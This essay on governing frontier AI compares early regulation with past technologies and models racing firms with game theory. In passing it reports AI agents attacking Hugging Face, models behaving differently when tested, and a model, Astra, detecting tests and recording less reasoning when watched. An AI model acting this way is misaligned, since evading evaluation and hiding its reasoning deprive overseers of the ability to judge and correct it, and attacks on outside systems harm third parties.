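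The main remaining question is pace, and two developments in 2026 bear on it. Slow adoption protects the public only from harms that can't happen until AI is adopted. Harm from AI that speeds up AI research doesn't depend on wider adoption, because the developers are its first users, and METR's November estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic concerns that use. When agents that OpenAI was running attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the attack didn't require any bank or hospital to adopt anything first. Resilience still looks like the right approach to fraud, phishing and most misuse, but it depends on society being able to recover.

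### Evidence that comes too late

Calls to wait for evidence can be a way to delay regulation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compare them with the demands for more proof that tobacco companies made in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies made in the 1980s. A high bar for evidence also gives more weight to risks that are easy to measure than to ones that are new or spread thinly across society. They argue that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence, and list 15 ways to do so, including registering models, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents.

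Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, thinks that even this may not be enough for the most serious risk. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in Time in October, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He doesn't claim the number is precise, and says it reflects how many basic disputes about AI remain open. Irving, who wants a pause now, mainly argues that people cannot expect to settle those disputes until it is too late to change course, so they must act while still disagreeing.

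In an August interview that Reed wrote up, Irving called the companies' plans for controlling superintelligence plausible but noted that all the evidence for them comes from models still below human level in important respects. Testing a plan on a superhuman system requires building one, and if the plan fails, everyone may die.

Anyone can make this argument about any technology they fear. It carries weight here because the feared harm is irreversible and there is already some partial evidence, including agents that break into outside systems and models that behave differently when tested. Neither behavior shows that superintelligence would kill everyone. But conclusive evidence could arrive at the same time as the disaster, in which case waiting for proof would mean not acting to prevent it.

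### Ways around the dilemma

Disclosure rules are the least risky way to start, because what regulators learn is useful whether the danger turns out to be large or small. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended this approach to California's governor in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They count simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence, alongside harms that have already happened. They suggest that companies publish information about their models, that the law protect outside testers and whistleblowers, and that someone collect reports of harm after release. They also want legislators to be able to replace the thresholds that decide who must comply, not just update the numbers.

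The EU's rules for general-purpose AI are an early test of making rules before the evidence is in. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what they had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Nobody drafting the Act in 2021 could have written that last question into law, but a general power to request information allowed the Commission to ask it.

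Asking companies for information does not guarantee that regulators learn the truth, however. Uuk describes an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, which the EU has little capacity to check. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit evaluating models has 36 people.

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated danger sign appears. People who disagree about whether the danger will ever come can still agree on what to do if it does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) contains a typical example on biological and chemical weapons.

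| Part | OpenAI's commitment | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model could give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training in making a known biological or chemical weapon | "Meaningful" has no number attached |
| Test | Automated tests, followed where needed by closer studies with experts | The results may be inconclusive, or the model may recognise the test |
| Measure | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | OpenAI may loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
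| Who judges | An internal advisory group recommends, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them | The people who decide would bear the cost of holding back |

Such promises have had some effect. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If testing is unreliable, commitments of this kind depend on companies acting without proof of danger, as these did.

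The failures can also occur together. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, by Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the testing of OpenAI's model Astra. The model could detect about half the time that it was in a test, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers said that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they did not know whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. Indifference alone doesn't explain the release, because OpenAI had earlier paused its largest training run for some weeks to tighten security, at real expense. A commitment to act only on clear evidence of danger permits a release when the evidence is unclear. Requiring clear evidence of safety, and letting an outsider judge it, would fix most of the failures in the table's right-hand column, but companies would find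 that much more expensive.

Legislators can also give a rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they renew it. Experience in other fields suggests that renewal depends more on a rule's political support than on its merits. The American ban on many assault weapons, passed in 1994 for ten years, lapsed in 2004 when Congress failed to renew it. The Patriot Act of 2001 put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. An expiry date on AI safety rules would also force a vote when models were much more capable and their makers much richer. Expiry dates make more sense for the parts that go out of date fastest, such as the size of training run that brings a model under the rules, than for a basic duty to report accidents.

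### Debate without a rule

The objections about wrong targets and entrenchment apply mostly to detailed rules, but the objection about incumbents also applies to debate. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of human extinction. If he is right, companies can bias the debate without writing any laws, which is a reason to bring more people into it. By contrast, the claim that warnings sped up the race counts against debate itself, because warnings can inspire founders even when no rules follow.

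In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, which means deliberately slowing it without halting it (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Their request falls between debate and a rule, and they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, National Review's suspicion of early movers applies fully to it. The other objections to early rules apply much less, because a government that had built the tools could look at the evidence and decide not to use them.

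## Did early debate help with other technologies?

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 are the usual example of early debate done well. They had joined pieces of DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA, and they stopped some of their own experiments before anyone had been hurt.

### Scientists who stopped themselves

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a tumour virus, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer gene and demanded that Berg stop the experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg at first saw no real danger, but Mertz dropped the plan.

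In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until an international conference could assess the risks. About 140 people, mostly biologists, attended the conference from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* records that they agreed researchers should design containment into every experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. They also set out four levels of physical containment, which *CRISPR as agent* describes, and most of the postponed work could resume under them.

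The scientists could not measure the danger without running some of the experiments. *Trust in Science* quotes a participant, Philippe Kourilsky, who asked how anyone could learn the truth "without taking a minimum of risk". Graded containment was a reasonable answer because biologists could work with weakened strains of *E. coli* that died outside the laboratory. AI developers have no equally good substitute because a weaker model may lack the ability that people fear.

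The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976 that bound the researchers it funded. It began loosening them in 1978, as experiments showed that the hazards were much smaller than feared, and within a few years it had exempted most of the work. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter. But the precautions were worth taking to find out how serious the hazards were, since the moratorium lasted about seven months and the guidelines did not stop the field from growing quickly.

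Commercial development went differently. Two signatories of the letter, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had invented basic techniques on which Stanford filed a patent in November 1974, during the moratorium. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Stanford argued that the patent would help it ensure that the technology was used safely, but Yi finds little evidence that it did. In the race to clone insulin, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules.

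Ethan Signer, who had taught Mertz at MIT, had called for a public discussion of "who decides how and to whom gene manipulation is to be applied". The Asilomar participants mostly discussed technical risks, and one later complained that they had done little or nothing about the effects of big business on universities and society. By the time others took up those questions, the patent application had been filed and investors were involved.

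### A limit anyone could count

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, was born in England in July 1978. Four years later the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on the new techniques, with members from medicine, law, theology and social work as well as science. In its 1984 report, most members recommended allowing licensed research on human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation and making later research a crime.

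The Warnock committee limited embryo research to the first 14 days because the primitive streak, the first sign of a body's axis, appears at about that point, and an embryo can no longer split into twins after it. Warnock acknowledged that biology did not dictate the exact number. She thought the law needed a limit that anybody could apply by counting days.

The argument continued after the report. Three committee members opposed all embryo research, and in 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have stopped it, but the bill ran out of time. Medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority that year. Doctors then had time to show the uses of the research, including testing embryos for inherited disease. Parliament put the 14-day limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, which also created a regulator.

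For decades Warnock's 14-day limit did not restrict scientists, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for that long. In 2016 two laboratories reached about 13 days and stopped. In 2021 the main international society of stem-cell researchers dropped its blanket opposition to going further, and in 2024 the British regulator recommended a 28-day limit. The limit became controversial among scientists once it began to prevent work they could do.

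### Bombs and lasers

An early agreement on atomic energy had much more powerful supporters. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union before anyone used the bomb, but Churchill refused. On 14 June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect the rest. No state would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

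Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed reversing the order by banning and destroying the weapons before settling the controls. Each government wanted the other to bear the risk during the transition. Baruch's plan would have let the Americans keep their monopoly while foreign inspectors toured Soviet industry. The Americans would have had to disarm first under Gromyko's plan, with no means of detecting the bomb Stalin was already building. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted on 31 December, ten members supported the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

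Neither side had waited for the result. The US Navy began atomic tests at Bikini Atoll on 1 July 1946, and that August Congress restricted the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The plan came early in that only one country had the weapon, but the "veil of ignorance" had already lifted, since the leader was known and the plan asked it to give up its lead. Bohr's approach would at least have come before that, though it is hard to believe that Stalin, whose spies were already inside the American project, would have settled for a promise.

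Governments found it much easier to give up blinding lasers. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together doctors, lawyers and military experts to study it. In October 1995 states adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company had been marketing a portable laser earlier that year, and the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted one that autumn. The ban has largely held. It allows laser rangefinders and target designators, so armies gave up only a weapon they had barely begun to buy.

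A ban can fail even when nearly every country signs it. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. The convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it by running a vast germ-weapons programme until the country dissolved.

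### The scientist who went ahead

In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington on editing human genes. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to the practice. Three years later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans and did not warn the public.

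The condemnation was nearly universal. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime. The summit did not prevent the experiment, but it had settled what most scientists would think of it, and no rush of imitators followed. That record is tolerable when each breach affects a few children, but it would be useless for a technology whose first breach could be catastrophic.

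### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria may be such a technology. The molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms, and living things overwhelmingly use one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems, viruses and predators might fail to recognise it, and it could spread through people, crops and wild animals.

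BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) dates the first warning to 1992. That warning had little effect, and the European Union, the United States and China all funded work towards mirror life, some of it as late as 2019. Even experts underestimated the danger. According to the post *biological risk from the mirror world*, the Harvard geneticist George Church said in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect people. Church later signed a warning by a group of scientists, published in *Science* in December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of these scientists had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds.

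Institutions responded quickly by their usual standards. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called for red lines well before mirror organisms become feasible. In July a footnote in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for creating them. Scientists and officials met again in Singapore in September. These responses came long before anyone could create such organisms, an ability that Glickstein (2026) estimates is ten to 30 years away in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*.

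No state has yet agreed to a binding international ban. The American prohibition applies only to federally funded research, as the 1976 guidelines did, and its drafters concede that they need further legislation to stop dangerous research funded by others. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a British biosecurity expert, told The Biologist in *Danger in the mirror* that he was disappointed by the lack of an immediate moratorium.

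Scientists also disagree about how far the research should go. Mirror molecules make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and nobody wants to stop that work. The dispute is over the steps between making these molecules and making a mirror cell, especially building a mirror ribosome, which the cell would need to make its proteins. Some researchers want the ribosome for manufacturing drugs, while Fady would rather they did not build it. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote a 2025 warning on the subject, told BBC Science Focus that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome". David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts the danger, arguing that some mirror molecules provoke strong immune responses in animals and that several common antibiotics should still work.

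Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that adjusting the rules as evidence arrives, which worked for recombinant DNA, would give little protection against mirror life. They expect few reliable warning signs, and think it may be too late to contain the first organism once it exists. They also want the United States to renounce mirror life even if it suspects a rival of pursuing it. A government gives up little by making that promise, because a mirror bacterium that would kill its owner's population along with the enemy's is a poor weapon. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) similarly contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and already existed when experts raised the alarm.

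### Technologies that nobody settled in time

Early warnings about the internet did not lead to prompt action. Bommasani and colleagues trace its weak security to protocols that engineers designed for a small, trusted community. A 1976 article documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines online, and within a day it had compromised between 5% and 10% of them. Morris was convicted, but the weaknesses remained as commercial networks were built on the internet.

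Tobacco companies used debate to delay decisions. Strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. Manufacturers whose own research confirmed the harm paid for statements stressing uncertainty, and one executive wrote that "doubt is our product". In 1966 American packets had to carry a mild one-line warning, and weak federal rules then blocked stronger state ones. Four tobacco companies finally settled with the American states in 1998, for payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues describe oil companies doing much the same over climate change. Exxon's scientists forecast warming fairly accurately while the company called such forecasts speculative.

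Social media companies once had a simple way to control who joined. In 2004 Facebook admitted only students with a university email address. It opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006, and governments spent most of the next two decades deciding whether to allow children on social media. Australia's ban on under-16s, the first in the world, took effect in December 2025. Biometric Update's *Age assurance reshapes the internet as platform accountability gains ground* reports that, in early surveys, a significant share of teenagers had evaded the ban.

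Britain plans similar restrictions, which means checking adults' ages too. In a YouGov poll of 2,155 recent users, 52% said they would probably stop using their main platform if it asked for a photo of their passport or driving licence. Biometric Update's *How Big Brother Watch turned an age check into a social media exodus* objects that the poll left out less intrusive methods, such as estimating age from a face. Even so, a regulator in 2026 has to win over tens of millions of adults who have never had to prove their age to use social media.

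Late rules sometimes work. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, half a century into the age of the car, and the American government required belts in new cars from 1968. In 1984 most Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them, but hardly anyone objects today. Belts were easy to add late because manufacturers could install them without redesigning cars, roads or suburbs. Internet security was harder to add late because it depended on the design that everything else used.

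### What the successes have in common

The table sets the cases side by side. "Cheating" means breaking the restraint that people had agreed or proposed.

| Case | How early | Who took part | What restraint cost | How easily others could see cheating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Before wide use | Mostly biologists | Months of delay, then extra precautions | Fairly easily, through colleagues and funders | Rules mostly kept, then loosened |
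| Embryo research, 1982–90 | Before anyone could reach the limit | Mixed committee, then Parliament | Nothing until about 2016 | Fairly easily, through licensing | Limit kept for decades, now under pressure |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | After first use, before a second nuclear power | Governments | America's monopoly or Soviet hopes of a bomb | With difficulty, without inspectors | No agreement; Soviet test in 1949 |
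| Blinding lasers, 1986–95 | Before wide use | Red Cross, experts, governments | A minor weapon | Fairly easily, from injuries | Ban largely kept |
| Germline editing, 2015 | Before the first birth | Scientists and ethicists | Little for most, fame for one | With difficulty, until a birth | One known breach, then prison |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | At least ten years before the capability | Scientists, then UN bodies and governments | Almost nothing | With difficulty, in small laboratories | Funding bar in the US, no binding ban |
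| Internet security | Early warnings, late action | Engineers and academics | Little at first, a great deal later | No rule to break | Weaknesses locked in |
| Tobacco | Long after wide use | Doctors, companies, legislators | A large industry's profits | With difficulty, while companies hid research | Decades of delay, then a settlement |
| Social media | After billions had joined | Platforms, parents, legislators | Checks on adults as well as children | Platforms often miss it | Bans that many teenagers evade |

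How much people had to give up explains more of the differences in the table than when the debate took place. People gave up blinding lasers and growing embryos past 14 days without losing much, but they would not give up the bomb. Being able to detect violations easily helps, but it doesn't seem essential when there is little to gain from breaking the rules. When there is a lot to gain, as there was for the Soviet biological weapons programme, a promise that nobody can check is worth very little. Clear limits also helped, because a laboratory can tell whether an embryo has passed 14 days more easily than it can decide whether a ribosome is too close to life.

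Early debate still helped in a way the cost column doesn't show, because it reached some people before the technology was entrenched and restraint became harder. Mertz had not built a career on putting SV40 into *E. coli*, and there was no mirror-life industry to protect in 2024. Facebook could have kept some check on its users in 2006 with much less burden than governments are now asking platforms and adults to accept.

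Nine cases cannot prove any of this. Historians tend to write about successful restraint and about disasters that followed ignored warnings. They rarely write about committees that worried about a technology that never worked, or about useful inventions that governments stopped funding out of fear. Including those cases would make early debate look less productive and sometimes harmful. Bommasani and colleagues deliberately chose moments when regulation could have changed the result. That is sensible for drawing lessons, but it excludes cases where regulation would have changed nothing.

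Another problem with the successes is that people might have held back anyway if they had little to give up. Armies might have lost interest in blinding lasers even without a protocol, and for years Warnock's limit forbade something impossible. The best evidence that debate changed anything comes from people who dropped their plans, such as Mertz and the scientists who had hoped to build mirror life until they studied the risks.

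### Which cases resemble frontier AI?

Bommasani and colleagues warn against pushing their own comparisons too far. They do not accuse AI companies of sharing the tobacco industry's motives, and they note that people can refuse to smoke but cannot opt out of AI's effects on society. They also think that decades of debate, though tolerable for seat belts, would be far too long for AI.

Irving's greatest worry about superintelligence, that the decisive test of the danger might also be the disaster, applies to mirror bacteria too. But almost nobody gains from a mirror bacterium, whereas AI companies already earn billions from each generation of models and governments expect military power from the next. The world gave up little by refusing mirror life, so that response is weak evidence that it would refuse a dangerous technology with large rewards.

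The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for superintelligence, and its failure is discouraging. In AI, too, a few developers hold the lead, the prize could be enormous, and each side fears being the first to stop. Agreement may be harder now because in 1946 one government owned the whole American programme and could offer to give it up in a single speech, while in 2026 frontier AI belongs to companies whose customers and shareholders want more of it. It may be easier in another respect, because the United States had a monopoly then, while today's leaders have close rivals at home and in China and can't be as sure of keeping the lead they would be giving up.

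Recombinant DNA is the better guide for the AI that companies are selling now. The experts who raised the alarm also had the most to gain, and some of them went on to found the industry, as happened in AI. Their safety rules worked fairly well because the hazards turned out to be small and because the NIH, which paid for much of the research, could revise the rules and cut off funding to anyone who ignored them. AI companies have copied the graded levels of containment but have no equivalent of the NIH. The laser ban suggests that states could also give up particular uses of AI early, provided that armies and companies don't yet depend on them.

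## Why might AI development lead to conflict?

In 1946 the American and Soviet governments both said they wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but neither would take the risk of going first. Companies and governments building AI are in a similar position. They could end up in a dangerous race because each expects the others to keep going, even if none of them is reckless or hostile.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models such a race among teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the team's level of care, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster. A winner that took 0.7 care has a 30% chance of disaster.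 The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team hates losing. At 0, a team doesn't mind who builds a safe AI, while at 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

A team that takes fewer precautions is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The teams keep cutting precautions until none can gain by cutting more on its own. The remaining risk depends on what the teams know about each other, as the table shows. The table's figures come from the model's formulas with each team's skill ranging from 0 to 2, so differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

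| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity and more teams raise the risk of disaster, and, more surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' skills. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When all the skills are public, the leader has to cut its care until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to overtake. At full enmity, the leader's care then equals its lead, so a team that is 0.3 ahead takes 0.3 care and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

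The finding has exceptions, since Armstrong and colleagues' own formulas make public knowledge safer than private knowledge when enmity and the importance of skill are both low. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes two opposing effects, with rivals competing less when they discover they are far apart but cutting corners when they discover they are close. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is likely to decide them. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case, because even the slimmest lead guarantees a win. In any case, AI companies can't go back to not knowing where their rivals stand, since they publish test scores with nearly every release, and those scores show that the race is close.

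### Two games that look alike

Some of the evidence about the AI race fits a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, the game people often use to describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, named after a parable of Rousseau's, hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them hold their places, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. In the table, a firm either paces or races, and the numbers show how good each outcome is for it.

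| The firm | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paces | Paces | 4 | 4 |
| Races | Paces | 5 | 3 |
| Paces | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ here only in the value of racing while the rival paces, which is 5 in the first and 3 in the second. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm races even if it is certain that its rival will pace, because 5 is more than 4. In the stag hunt, it would rather pace if it trusts its rival to do the same. Suppose it thinks the rival will pace with probability *p*. Pacing is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so pacing is better only if *p* is above two thirds. A firm that is 60% sure its rival will pace expects 2.4 from pacing and 2.6 from racing, so it races. If the rival reasons the same way, both end up with 2 when they could have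 had 4.

The remedies also differ. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to punish racing or change the payoffs, while in a stag hunt it may be enough to convince each side that the other is holding back. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that the AI race is two nested stag hunts, one among companies inside another between Washington and Beijing. Company leaders' statements offer some support for this. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied "I think so", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed.

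But they could say so without giving anything up, and someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everybody else to stop. Which game they are in depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose winning alone is worth 6 if all goes well and nothing if it ends in disaster. At a 50% risk of disaster, racing alone is worth 3 and the game is a stag hunt. At 20%, it is worth 4.8 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments with the same interests could therefore be playing different games because one takes the warnings more seriously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the prisoner's dilemma for related reasons. They think people overrate the prize and forget that racing makes rivals more likely to race.

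Fear of losing can also drive people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players' appetite for risk could not explain unsafe play alone; early choices, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also helped to explain it. Each player's risk affected only that player, whereas an AI disaster would also harm the rival. The experiment therefore didn't test how people behave when their opponent's recklessness endangers them too.

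### How far a race goes

The stag hunt explains why firms might race but not when they would stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a July paper by economists at MIT and Columbia, addresses that question with a model in which two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Profits rise with a firm's own technology and fall with its rival's. The leading firm's technology level determines the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and that risk disappears once development stops.

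A firm keeps going as long as the proportional gain in profit from going slightly further exceeds the rate at which it risks losing everything to disaster.

Suppose the firms divide a market of fixed size, and a firm at level *t* whose rival is at level *s* gets the share e^(*at*) / (e^(*at*) + e^(*as*)). The proportional gain from advancing further is then *a* × e^(*as*) / (e^(*at*) + e^(*as*)). When the firms are level, this is always *a*/2. When the rival stays at zero, it is *a* / (e^(*at*) + 1), which shrinks as the firm advances because it already has most of the customers. Let the disaster rate be *bt*, which grows steadily with the technology, with *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.02.

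| Level of development | Gain when the firms are level | Gain when the rival is at zero | Disaster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 12.4% | 4% |
| 3.7 | 20% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 20% | 4.8% | 10% |
| 10 | 20% | 0.7% | 20% |

Fudenberg and Koh proved that if each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the race always ends between two points. The lower point, here about 3.7, is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left zero. The upper point, here 10, is where a firm level with its rival would stop if it thought the rival was about to freeze. In their own version of this example, the disaster rate grows exponentially, but a rate that grows linearly meets the same assumptions and gives simpler numbers.

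The race can't go past 10 because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it, find further progress no longer worthwhile, and stop too. The firms also can't agree to stop together at 5, because both know that once one had stopped, the other would do better to continue alone to about 6.7. They either stop together at 10 or stop at different times somewhere below it.

Adding up the disaster rate along the way gives a 13% chance of disaster by the lower limit, 3.7, and a 63% chance by the higher one, 10. The market in this example never grows, so if both firms stop at 10, each has half the customers, just as it did at the start. Someone who owned both firms would never have begun. Real AI products do create new markets and benefits, so the example exaggerates the waste, but it shows how two well-informed and sensible firms can run a better-than-even risk of ruin for no gain.

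### Slow news and little trust

Suppose now that a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. The firm that stops first makes no further progress, while its rival takes its customers and continues to risk disaster. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its plan alone. Stopping together can also be stable, but nothing ensures that the firms will manage it. If the delay is short enough, both firms always stop eventually. Each still hopes to stop second, so they overshoot the upper limit, but by less as the delay shrinks.

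In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, continued development brings disaster after one unit of time on average, and endless racing is stable only if news takes more than 15 units to arrive. With numbers like these, slow news alone would rarely cause endless racing.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm suspects that the other may be "crazy", meaning it will never stop. There are then three zones, depending on how likely each firm thinks the other is to be sensible.

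- With low trust, every stable outcome is a race to disaster.
- With medium trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both stable. Neither firm will stop first without expecting the other to stop at the same moment.
- With high trust, stopping first can pay, and the probability that two sensible firms race for ever falls quickly. If the odds that a rival is sensible are twice the level at which this zone begins, that probability is at most one in four.

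More transparency can move firms into a worse zone. In the same numerical example, suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is sensible.

| Average delay before a firm learns its rival has stopped | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 units | Both stop at once, or both race to disaster |
| Between about 0.6 and 2.3 units | Both race to disaster |
| Less than about 0.6 units | One firm stops first and a sensible rival follows once it finds out. Other outcomes remain possible, but the chance that two sensible firms race for ever has a ceiling, which falls towards 30% as news gets faster |

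When firms are slow to learn whether a rival has stopped, they have a lot to lose by waiting to check, so a sensible firm will stop on the agreed date. If they find out somewhat faster, they lose little by waiting, so each prefers to keep racing until it sees the other stop, and neither does. Only when they find out very quickly is it worth stopping first, because a sensible rival will follow almost immediately.

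In Fudenberg and Koh's example, 8% trust can be enough, compared with 67% in the stag hunt, because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. A firm will therefore stop even if the attempt to stop together will probably fail. Nobody knows the real payoffs, but modest improvements in monitoring may disappoint or backfire unless trust improves too.

The result also assumes that stopping is safe. If existing models remain dangerous after development ends, a firm gains less by stopping, and its incentive to stop depends on how fast the danger is growing. A severe but constant danger wouldn't restrain any firm. Firms that already expect to be ruined race for longer because they have little left to protect.

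### Slowing down and starting again

Stopping for good is an extreme choice, and in September the same economists published *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models firms that can slow down and speed up again. They assume that safety research can cope with a certain level of capability and that this level rises steadily. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm is above it. If the risk is low, the only stable choice is to race. If the risk is high, pacing themselves is a stable choice for the firms and permanent racing isn't. In between, either can happen, and both firms would be better off pacing themselves.

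One example shows how small the obstacle to slowing down can be. A firm with a slight lead gets 0.345, measured against its current profits, if it races at once. If it slows until its rival catches up and the rival then races on, it gets 0.340. If the rival joins it in pacing instead, it gets 0.370, by the same formulas. A leader certain that its rival would race on would therefore race at once, but a one-in-five chance of cooperation would be enough to make slowing worthwhile. The result is encouraging for anyone who hopes companies will hold back without a law, though it relies on the companies seeing the danger accurately.

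Pacing also requires firms to see each other's progress. If a firm can keep its best AI models internal, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts, and in the middle range of risk, pacing collapses once this delay is too long. The strongest AI models of late 2026 are unreleased, so such delays already occur. In the model, faster safety research helps because firms that pace can then grow more quickly and give up less by not racing.

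### When the racers are states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but states have an additional reason to race, because a state that loses may fear for its survival, whereas a company may go bankrupt. No higher authority can enforce promises between states, so each relies on its own strength, and whatever it does to protect itself can make others feel less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. For example, an AI model that finds weaknesses in a country's own software, so that engineers can fix them, can also find weaknesses in another country's power grid. The other country can't tell which use the model's owner intends, so it has to prepare for an attack.

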